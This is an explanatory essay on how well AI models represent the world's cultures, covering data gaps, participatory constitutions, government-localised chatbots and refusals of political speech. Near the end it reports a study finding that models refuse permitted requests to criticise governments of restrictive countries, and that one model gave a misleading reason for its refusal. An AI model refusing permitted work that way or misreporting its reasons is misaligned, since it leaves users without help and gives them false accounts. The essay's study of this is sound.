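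### Where people drop out

A model's training text comes mostly from people who are online. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline. The Xinhua journalist 王 (2026) reports in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* that, by the agency's figures, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, as are 82% of people in cities, compared with 63% in rural areas.

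Developers then discard much of what people have written, keeping pages that meet somebody's definition of good writing. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite these filters as one way developers' values enter a model. They draw on a study by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, who found that a filter like GPT-3's favored school newspapers from richer, better educated and more urban parts of the United States. Lists of banned words can do similar damage. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that a list Google had used to clean a large web dataset had removed 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those in White American English. Most large developers do not disclose their current filters, so outsiders cannot update these figures.

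Plum and colleagues add that when a dataset includes only a little text in a language, that text tends to be in the language's most prestigious variety. The worker's mixed Nepali would be among the first kinds of Nepali to be left out.

Surveys reach fewer places than the internet does. Agarwal and colleagues report that the survey behind the PLURAL dataset covers 92 countries. That is less than half of the world's total. Surveys may also miss many residents of the countries they cover. The World Values Survey's 2010 sample in Qatar consisted only of citizens, although most people who live there are foreigners.

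Raters' pay varies widely. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the raters all lived in the United States and earned at least $15.50 an hour. Earlier in 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

Hiring people in poorer countries does not necessarily bring their values into the model. When OpenAI surveyed some of the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, more were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. But Ziems and colleagues note that managers and clients often decide which values the labels should express. A Bangladeshi rater who applies a Californian company's guidelines may therefore not bring a Bangladeshi view of divorce into the model.

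Finally, people who cannot use a chatbot send its developer no conversations or complaints. 王 reports that in low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, and 5G networks cover 4% of the population. Language can also raise the cost, because developers often charge businesses by the token, and a sentence costs twice as much in a language where the model splits it into twice as many tokens.

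Studies of users in poorer countries also tend to reach the better connected ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a website that offers small paid tasks. Many participants were students, and the study missed people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp or a search engine.

### How representative is a sample?

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, put a number on who is missing. They divide the population into groups, such as young women in Kenya, and compare each group's share of the sample, p_i, with its share of the world, q_i:

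GRI = 1 − ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

The index is 1 minus the distance D that researchers use to compare models' answers with people's. A score of 1 means the sample mirrors the population. Hadfield and Konya applied the index to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a series of online consultations about AI with roughly 1,000 people per round. Hadfield works for the project, so this is partly a self-assessment, though a frank one.

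| Groups compared | Average score over seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Religion | 0.81 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The sample balances men and women almost perfectly, but the match is much worse for smaller groups. Some of this is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79 on the last row. The World Values Survey averages 0.20 on that row because it covers fewer countries, even though it has more than fifty times as many respondents per wave.

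Researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. That has a price. Suppose 45% of a population is rural, but only 50 of 1,000 respondents are. Each rural answer then has to count nine times, and the weighted sample is only as precise as a balanced one of size

1,000 / (0.45²/0.05 + 0.55²/0.95) ≈ 229

By the same calculation, a typical round of Global Dialogues has an effective sample size of about 96 people when respondents are grouped by country and urban or rural residence. Weighting cannot make up for a group with no respondents.

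Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that their index makes a moral choice by counting every person in the world equally. A sample drawn this way can leave out small peoples entirely. The United Nations estimates that 476 million Indigenous people, about 6% of humanity, belong to some 5,000 distinct cultures. A proportional sample of 1,000 people would include about 60 Indigenous people. The researchers also offer a version that sets each group's target in proportion to the square root of its population. A people of 1 million would then get one-eighth as many places as a nation of 64 million, instead of one sixty-fourth.

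### When a country stands for a culture

An index can detect gaps only for the groups it lists, and this one has no category for caste, Indigenous identity or migration status. Researchers in the wider field have hardly agreed on what they are measuring, either. Plum and colleagues cite a review of more than 90 papers on culture in language models, none of which explicitly defined culture.

A national average can misrepresent the views of a large minority. Muslims were about 14% of India's population at the 2011 census. Suppose they rate some practice, on average, 3 points higher on a ten-point scale than other Indians do. The national average would then be 0.42 points above the other Indians' rating and 2.58 points below the Muslims'. A model that matched the national average exactly would be close to the views of most Indians but far from those of about 200 million Muslims.

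A person's country can also be too little to identify the law that applies to them. In most of India, Hindus, Muslims and Christians have different family laws, so a model cannot determine which rules apply to an Indian woman's divorce from her nationality alone.

Caste is harder to study because so few datasets record it. India last published a full count of castes from its 1931 census and is due to count them again in 2027. Yet models have learned about caste. In 2023, Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues tested several on paired sentences about caste and religion in India, one stereotyped and one not. Most of the models strongly favoured the stereotypes, more than they favoured stereotypes about Western groups. Those models are now old, but the result illustrates a problem that more Indian text would not automatically solve. If people from dominant castes write most of that text, a model may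 learn their views of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, but little about Dalits' own views.

Tests of models in India have become much more local. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes Samiksha, which the organisation launched with Microsoft Research and Karya. Karya pays people across India for data work, and its workers wrote and assessed more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, on health, farming, education and law. This is a large improvement on translating American tests. But the review breaks Samiksha down by language and subject, not by the workers' caste or religion. A model could score well in Hindi overall and still give poor answers to a Dalit labourer whose landlord controls the village well.

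A country can be the wrong unit for representing Indigenous peoples. The Sámi, for example, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so a dataset organised by country splits them into four groups, each a tiny part of its national average.

### A closer look at Nepali migration

Migrants are also hard to assign to a country. In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) tried to record how Nepali migrants and their compatriots argue about leaving. They point out that PRISM, the dataset with participants born in 75 countries, has none from Nepal. They collected 2,148 YouTube comments about young people moving abroad, and three native speakers labelled 300 of them by the writer's stance on migration, main motive, values and mood. The speakers labelled the writer of "I want to go home but I can't" as trapped, driven by family duty and despairing.

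The native speakers judged that 116 of the 300 comments expressed no view on migration. When the researchers told GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label every comment, the models assigned a view to all 116 and agreed with one another more than the native speakers did. Letting the models abstain removed most of these errors, but all three still took a question about how much one can save abroad as support for migration. A developer who checked the labels by comparing the models would have missed this mistake because the models agreed so closely.

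The team also had three other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, answer questions as six kinds of Nepali. The answers showed each requested trait between 59% and 77% of the time, but all four traits together only 33% of the time. Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine traits. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. If success on each trait were independent, the models would get all four right in

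0.593 × 0.750 × 0.694 × 0.769 ≈ 0.24

or 24% of cases. They did somewhat better than that, so the low combined score mostly reflects having four chances to fail. The models imitated individualist and collectivist characters about equally well, although with 108 answers the study could have missed a gap of up to about 20 points.

NepPlural is more detailed than any national average, but it covers only people who comment on three YouTube channels, and they did not volunteer for it. The team removed names and other identifying details but warns that a search could still find the original comments.

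### Can a community refuse?

Communities can also lose out when their writing is included. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing is used to train language models don't know it. A community can end up supplying the material for a product it doesn't control and may have to pay for.

Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest response to this, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that a people should govern data about its members, lands and culture. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Unlike ordinary privacy rules, these give authority to the group, so a person who can agree to share her own medical record may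 still have no right to share her people's ceremony.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record phrases and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It built its own speech recognition from the recordings and declined to hand them to outside companies. Under its licence, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner, and any use must benefit Māori. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on data that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web. People at Te Hiku criticised OpenAI for using the language without Māori consent.

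Some advocates go further and argue that a community may refuse to be modelled at all. The case for refusal is strong when the material is archives, recordings or knowledge that a people keeps private, since outsiders have no claim to it. The case is also strong when a model would simulate members of the community. A company that asks a model to answer "as a Māori elder" gets an opinion that no elder has given, and may then feel less need to consult one.

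A complete refusal is harder to defend. A model that has none of a people's own writing will still describe them, using what missionaries, officials and tourists wrote. Refusal can also harm members who want the service. If leaders keep their language out of a health chatbot, a woman who speaks little else loses a private source of advice, and she may belong to an internal minority that those leaders represent badly. A developer can respect restrictions on particular material and still answer her, by having the model explain that some knowledge is not its to share and direct her to people who are allowed to share it.

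### A constitution from the public

Participation promises something between taking people's data and leaving them out. The people whom a model affects would help to write its rules.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and to vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

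consensus(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and the statement fails, however much larger the first group is. This partly answers *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to form their own group. If a community makes up 2% of each group and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.98², or 0.96, and passes.

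The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, and the two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. However, the public model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the whole spectrum, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

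Nobody outside the United States took part. The screening questions also removed people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, and the survey company could not balance the sample by race. The team started the discussion with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and 275 statements in all remained after moderation. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do so. Models that act as agents can now send emails, so rejecting that statement today would be a moral decision.

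The vote did not bind Anthropic, but the company used one result when it released Claude 3 in 2024, adding a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four answers to each of several prompts and explain their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the answers using its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The 80% figure is therefore an imperfect measure of public support for the rules.

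Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language. OpenAI also chose the prompts, which covered how a model already on sale should answer but not, for example, whether a company should sell companionship to lonely teenagers.

A later release of the data shows how minority views can disappear even after people have expressed them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) focuses on participants' own criteria for a good answer. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, while others wanted it to discuss men's power over women or to avoid moral and religious comment. The full dataset keeps these conflicts, but a condensed version keeps only up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, the criteria it kept were a neutral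 tone, cited evidence, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, which left out the Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Those participants probably included few villagers from Senegal, where the official language is French. The design also gave unusual ideas little chance to spread, because participants rated the researchers' criteria but never saw one another's.

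OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the survey suggested, rejected others and postponed the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondhand summary, gives an example of each. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite considerable support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

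The refusal may well have been right, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about what millions of personalised political messages could do to an election. But it shows that OpenAI kept the final say, and the company did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such exercises to help keep humanity in control of AI. So far, these exercises let the public advise the company but not overrule it.

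### A standing consultation

Global Dialogues is independent of any single developer and repeats its consultations. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*, the pilot asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions, in eight languages. It cost 1% to 10% as much as older methods, such as in-person deliberative polls ($1 million to $2 million) or global assemblies (over $10 million). Part of the saving comes from shallower participation, since people spend 15 to 60 minutes online instead of several days with experts and one another.

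The Collective Intelligence Project calls the dialogues the most representative signal in the world of what people want from AI. The index scores support only the narrower claim that the participants' mix of nationalities, ages and sexes is closer to the world's than that of the World Values Survey. The number of participants is unclear. According to the review, over 10,000 people took part in six dialogues during 2025, but the seven rounds that Hadfield and Konya analysed had about 7,500 participants in total.

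The review reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. None of them had promised to follow the results, and the review does not name a model whose behaviour changed because of a dialogue. Because the project is independent, it can ask questions that a company might avoid, but it has less power over the product than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own researchers have.

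### More data or a share in decisions

More data could fix many of the gaps in knowledge. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers to practical questions about voting. Local documents and local testers can help correct those answers. Better sampling can reach more villagers and people who do not read English. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing that a company can afford large representative samples if it wants them.

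Collecting more data doesn't settle what to do when participants disagree, or whether a company should build a product at all. Communities are left out of those decisions because of who gets to make them. A thousand more Senegalese participants would have added to the list of criteria about polygyny, but someone would still have had to cut it to four.

To give participants a real share in decisions, a company would need to make commitments before the consultation starts. It could state which rules are open to change, promise to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing, and let participants set part of the agenda. It would have to keep some limits that a vote cannot change, because a majority may want something that endangers other people. Communities that supply recordings or archives could negotiate a contract that also covers later uses. They need to do so before training, since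 a developer usually cannot remove one community's influence from a finished model without retraining it.

None of this guarantees that the right people will take part. A panel that meets in the capital during working hours will miss the poor. Paying participants and working through migrants' own organisations would help, as would Okin's idea of consulting women separately.

Better data could give the Nepali worker in Qatar a clear explanation of his contract in the language he uses. If his employer provides the chatbot, he also needs to know whether the employer can read his questions about unpaid wages. The developer and the employer decide this, and he can influence their decision only if they have to listen to workers like him.

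## What happens when a government asks for its own version?

A company that wants to adapt a model may find a government a convenient partner, because it can sign one contract for everybody, while consulting a cross-section of the country takes time and produces disagreement. But a government is not necessarily a good judge of the country's culture. Okin's question about who defines a group's norms applies to ministers as well as clerics, and a government has little reason to pass on the views of people who oppose it. It may not even represent most residents. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), nearly nine in ten people are foreigners, who cannot vote there.

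Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with data centres and a version of ChatGPT for their citizens, customised to the local language and culture. It also said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. These aims can conflict when the customer is a government that its people cannot vote out.

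Many local versions raise no such conflict. Estonia's education ministry is adapting ChatGPT for schools, and OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries* reports that the project reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. A chatbot can follow the Estonian mathematics curriculum without imposing anyone's morals on students. History lessons are harder, because Estonia's Russian-speaking minority does not always share the majority's view of the Soviet years.

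### OpenAI's limits on localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's rules for localisation, the adaptation of a model to a country's language, law and norms. Some of its commitments cover every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy.

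Other commitments apply only when OpenAI serves consumers directly, as it does with ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- A local version may sound different, but it must give the same facts with the same balance.
- If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify any information it has added.

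OpenAI says its general rules for model behaviour apply everywhere, but it promises factual balance and disclosure only for its own consumer products. That promise doesn't cover a chatbot that a ministry runs on an OpenAI model. On a plain reading, the ministry's chatbot could leave out opposition parties without telling anyone, unless OpenAI decided that this eroded participation in civic life.

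The rule about tone is also difficult to apply to moral advice. If two versions of ChatGPT give a woman the same facts about custody and maintenance after a divorce, but one praises her courage and the other reminds her of her duty, she has received opposite advice. Good localisation also often has to change the substance, since divorce law in Dubai differs from divorce law in Tallinn. OpenAI wants local systems to reflect "cultural norms and values" too, but it doesn't explain how they can do so through language and tone alone.

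### The version for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published these rules, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). People familiar with the project said the chatbot would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said this version was for the country's government. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

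The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person and describes a hope, not an agreed feature. Still, OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate the UAE. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where the law prohibits certain content. The harm from a separate government version would depend on its use. A ministry's press office already writes in line with official policy, so a chatbot that drafts the ministry's speeches would change little. The same chatbot could do more damage if an official used it to assess a migrant worker's complaint against a state-owned employer.

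OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have since signed several agreements. In the government project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules, and a pilot is already running on food imports. The partnership began early in the year, according to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that officials can trace each assessment to a rule, that they make the final decision, and that the computing takes place inside the UAE.

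The state news agency's account, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a tailored ChatGPT. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether OpenAI finished that version, dropped it, or made it part of a new five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. The agreement covers government, business and education. There is much more room for a political line in classroom teaching than in checking food permits.

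### Obeying, respecting and endorsing

Albergotti gives the example of a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked about gay rights might get a message from ChatGPT that the request violates the law. ChatGPT would be obeying the law, which is different from respecting or endorsing a norm.

Suppose a 19-year-old in that country asks whether something is wrong with him because he is attracted to men. A model that obeys the law withholds whatever the law forbids it to say. A model that respects local norms uses restrained language, acknowledges that his family may disapprove, and helps him think about what could happen if he told them. It could give the same answer in a country with no such law. A model that endorses the norm tells him that he is sick or sinful.

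OpenAI's rule about facts would stop ChatGPT from calling a gay man sick, because the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990. The rule would not clearly stop ChatGPT from calling him immoral, because that is a moral judgement. No law against promoting homosexuality requires a chatbot to condemn him, so a company that lets its model do so has taken a side and gone further than the law requires.

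Obeying the government can also do harm, because the young man may need to know how to avoid HIV or what to do if somebody blackmails him. OpenAI promises access to safety-critical information and plans to follow local law, but it doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict. A notice that information is missing would at least let him know to look elsewhere, though it could also expose him if a relative saw it on his phone.

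Companies have some room to limit the damage. Answering a worried teenager's question is not obviously promotion, so a company could read the ban narrowly instead of blocking the whole subject. It could also apply the restriction only in that country, as social media companies do when they block a post in one place but not elsewhere. Under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, companies that face conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights. If the law left no room for a safe answer, the company would have to consider whether to offer the service there at all.

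### Three companies' written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published guidance on contested values. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount". On most moral questions, the October 2025 version asks models to explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental rights are wrong. In its explanation of the document, OpenAI justifies this restraint by saying that if it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

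Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that it wants people of many traditions and religions to welcome Claude. It asks Claude, by default, to be even-handed on contested political questions and to keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself, without overstating weak evidence. Google similarly asks its Gemini app to present several viewpoints on divisive political, religious and moral subjects unless the user asks for a particular one.

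The companies differ more on what users are entitled to know. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it doesn't say why, and a business that builds on Claude cannot switch this off. OpenAI promises a fuller explanation, but only in its own consumer products. Anthropic's rule would therefore protect more users of a ministry's chatbot, if the ministry used a standard Claude model. The constitution does not fully cover models that Anthropic trains for specialised purposes, which could include a government's version.

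None of this guidance settles which questions count as contested in a particular country. More than 60 countries criminalise sex between men. A model could present both sides of those laws as a matter on which cultures differ, or condemn them as a violation of a fundamental right. Two developers could follow the same written rule and build models that give the 19-year-old opposite answers.

### Refusals without a government request

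Some models already criticise certain governments less readily than others, even outside the countries concerned, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, and its funding comes from a trust that Meta paid into.

In March 2026 its researchers gave ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about political authorities. Two asked for criticism, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified violence or joked about it. The targets came from five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The team used four targets in each place, repeated each request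 five times, and collected 13,524 responses. They sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, where the restrictive laws do not apply.

The models refused 34% of requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive places and 14% in the permissive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
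| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models show little or no gap, so developers can evidently avoid one. Google makes both the model with no refusals and one with a large gap, so a company's general policy cannot be the whole explanation. The kind of request also mattered. For both groups of places, models declined to give opinions 41% of the time and refused over 90% of requests about violence.

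Models also produced misleading explanations for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, with the explanation "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused. This is a problem for disclosure because a model that writes its own notice may cite a rule that doesn't exist. A trustworthy notice would have to come from a record of the restrictions the company has imposed.

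The Board could not identify the cause of the gap. Taiwan is a reason to doubt that models simply copy local law. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests to criticise Taiwanese authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Models may have learned to treat anything close to China's politics as sensitive. (The Board's Taiwan figures for several other companies' models contradict its overall ones, apparently because of mislabelled rows.)

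Another possible cause is training text shaped by a government, which Waight and colleagues traced in China. This does not require a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots, and the researchers found no evidence of one, according to *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

Some refusals may come from concern for the user. The flyer prompt placed the protest in the country being criticized, so a model could reasonably assume that a user who wanted a flyer against the Saudi government was in Saudi Arabia. Among answers that advised against protesting, 57% mentioned risk when the place was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. But a model can warn about the danger and still write the flyer. It could also ask where the user is, since an exile in Brisbane faces different risks from a student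 in Riyadh.

The sample of countries was small. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a margin of error from about 3 to 27. They tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra safety filters turned off, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

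Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the problem censorship. The Board is more cautious and says the pattern could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". Nobody has shown that a government ordered these refusals, but an exile who wants help with a flyer is refused whether or not one did. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when legal restrictions or government pressure have shaped an answer.

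### For and against local versions

The best argument for local versions is self-government. Few countries can build a leading model, so most must adapt a foreign one or accept its defaults, which fit no country well. An elected government has a better claim than a Californian company to decide what a school chatbot teaches, and voters can remove that government if they disagree. Local versions can also improve service for speakers of languages and dialects that developers have neglected. According to Albergotti, OpenAI can do this by making better use of the language samples a model has already learned from, without retraining it from scratch.

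A country that adapts an American model still depends on the United States. OpenAI said in 2025 that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. In November 2026, it announced a partnership with Chile's government and said a US Commerce Department export programme supported the deal. Chile may gain influence over how its civil servants use the technology, but OpenAI still controls the models and decides what they must never do. A regional model offers more independence, though its values may still be foreign, as Agarwal and colleagues found.

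The main argument against local versions is that a government may cite culture as a reason when its aim is to protect itself. People know to be sceptical of a state newspaper, but they may trust a familiar chatbot that repeats the same claims. Each concession also makes the next harder to refuse, because other governments can ask for the same terms. Migrants and dissenters then have to use a service that others have adapted for them.

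Refusing a government's request may not prevent any of this. The UAE has its own Falcon models, and a refusal could leave residents without a service that at least discloses its omissions. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open models on their phones. Open models help people who know how to run them and dare to, but probably not a frightened teenager who shares a phone.

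A government has a strong case for a local version when it wants better handling of dialect, school curricula or local law, but a weak one when it wants the model to follow its political line, because it would then be judging criticism of itself. Many requests will combine the two. A company could separate them by publishing what the government asked for and letting independent testers put the same questions to the local and global versions. The testers should include migrants and dissenters, and the questions should cover unpaid wages and police abuse as well as grammar. If the local version explains labour law more clearly but no longer mentions how to complain about a ministry, the company can keep the clearer explanation and restore the information about complaints.
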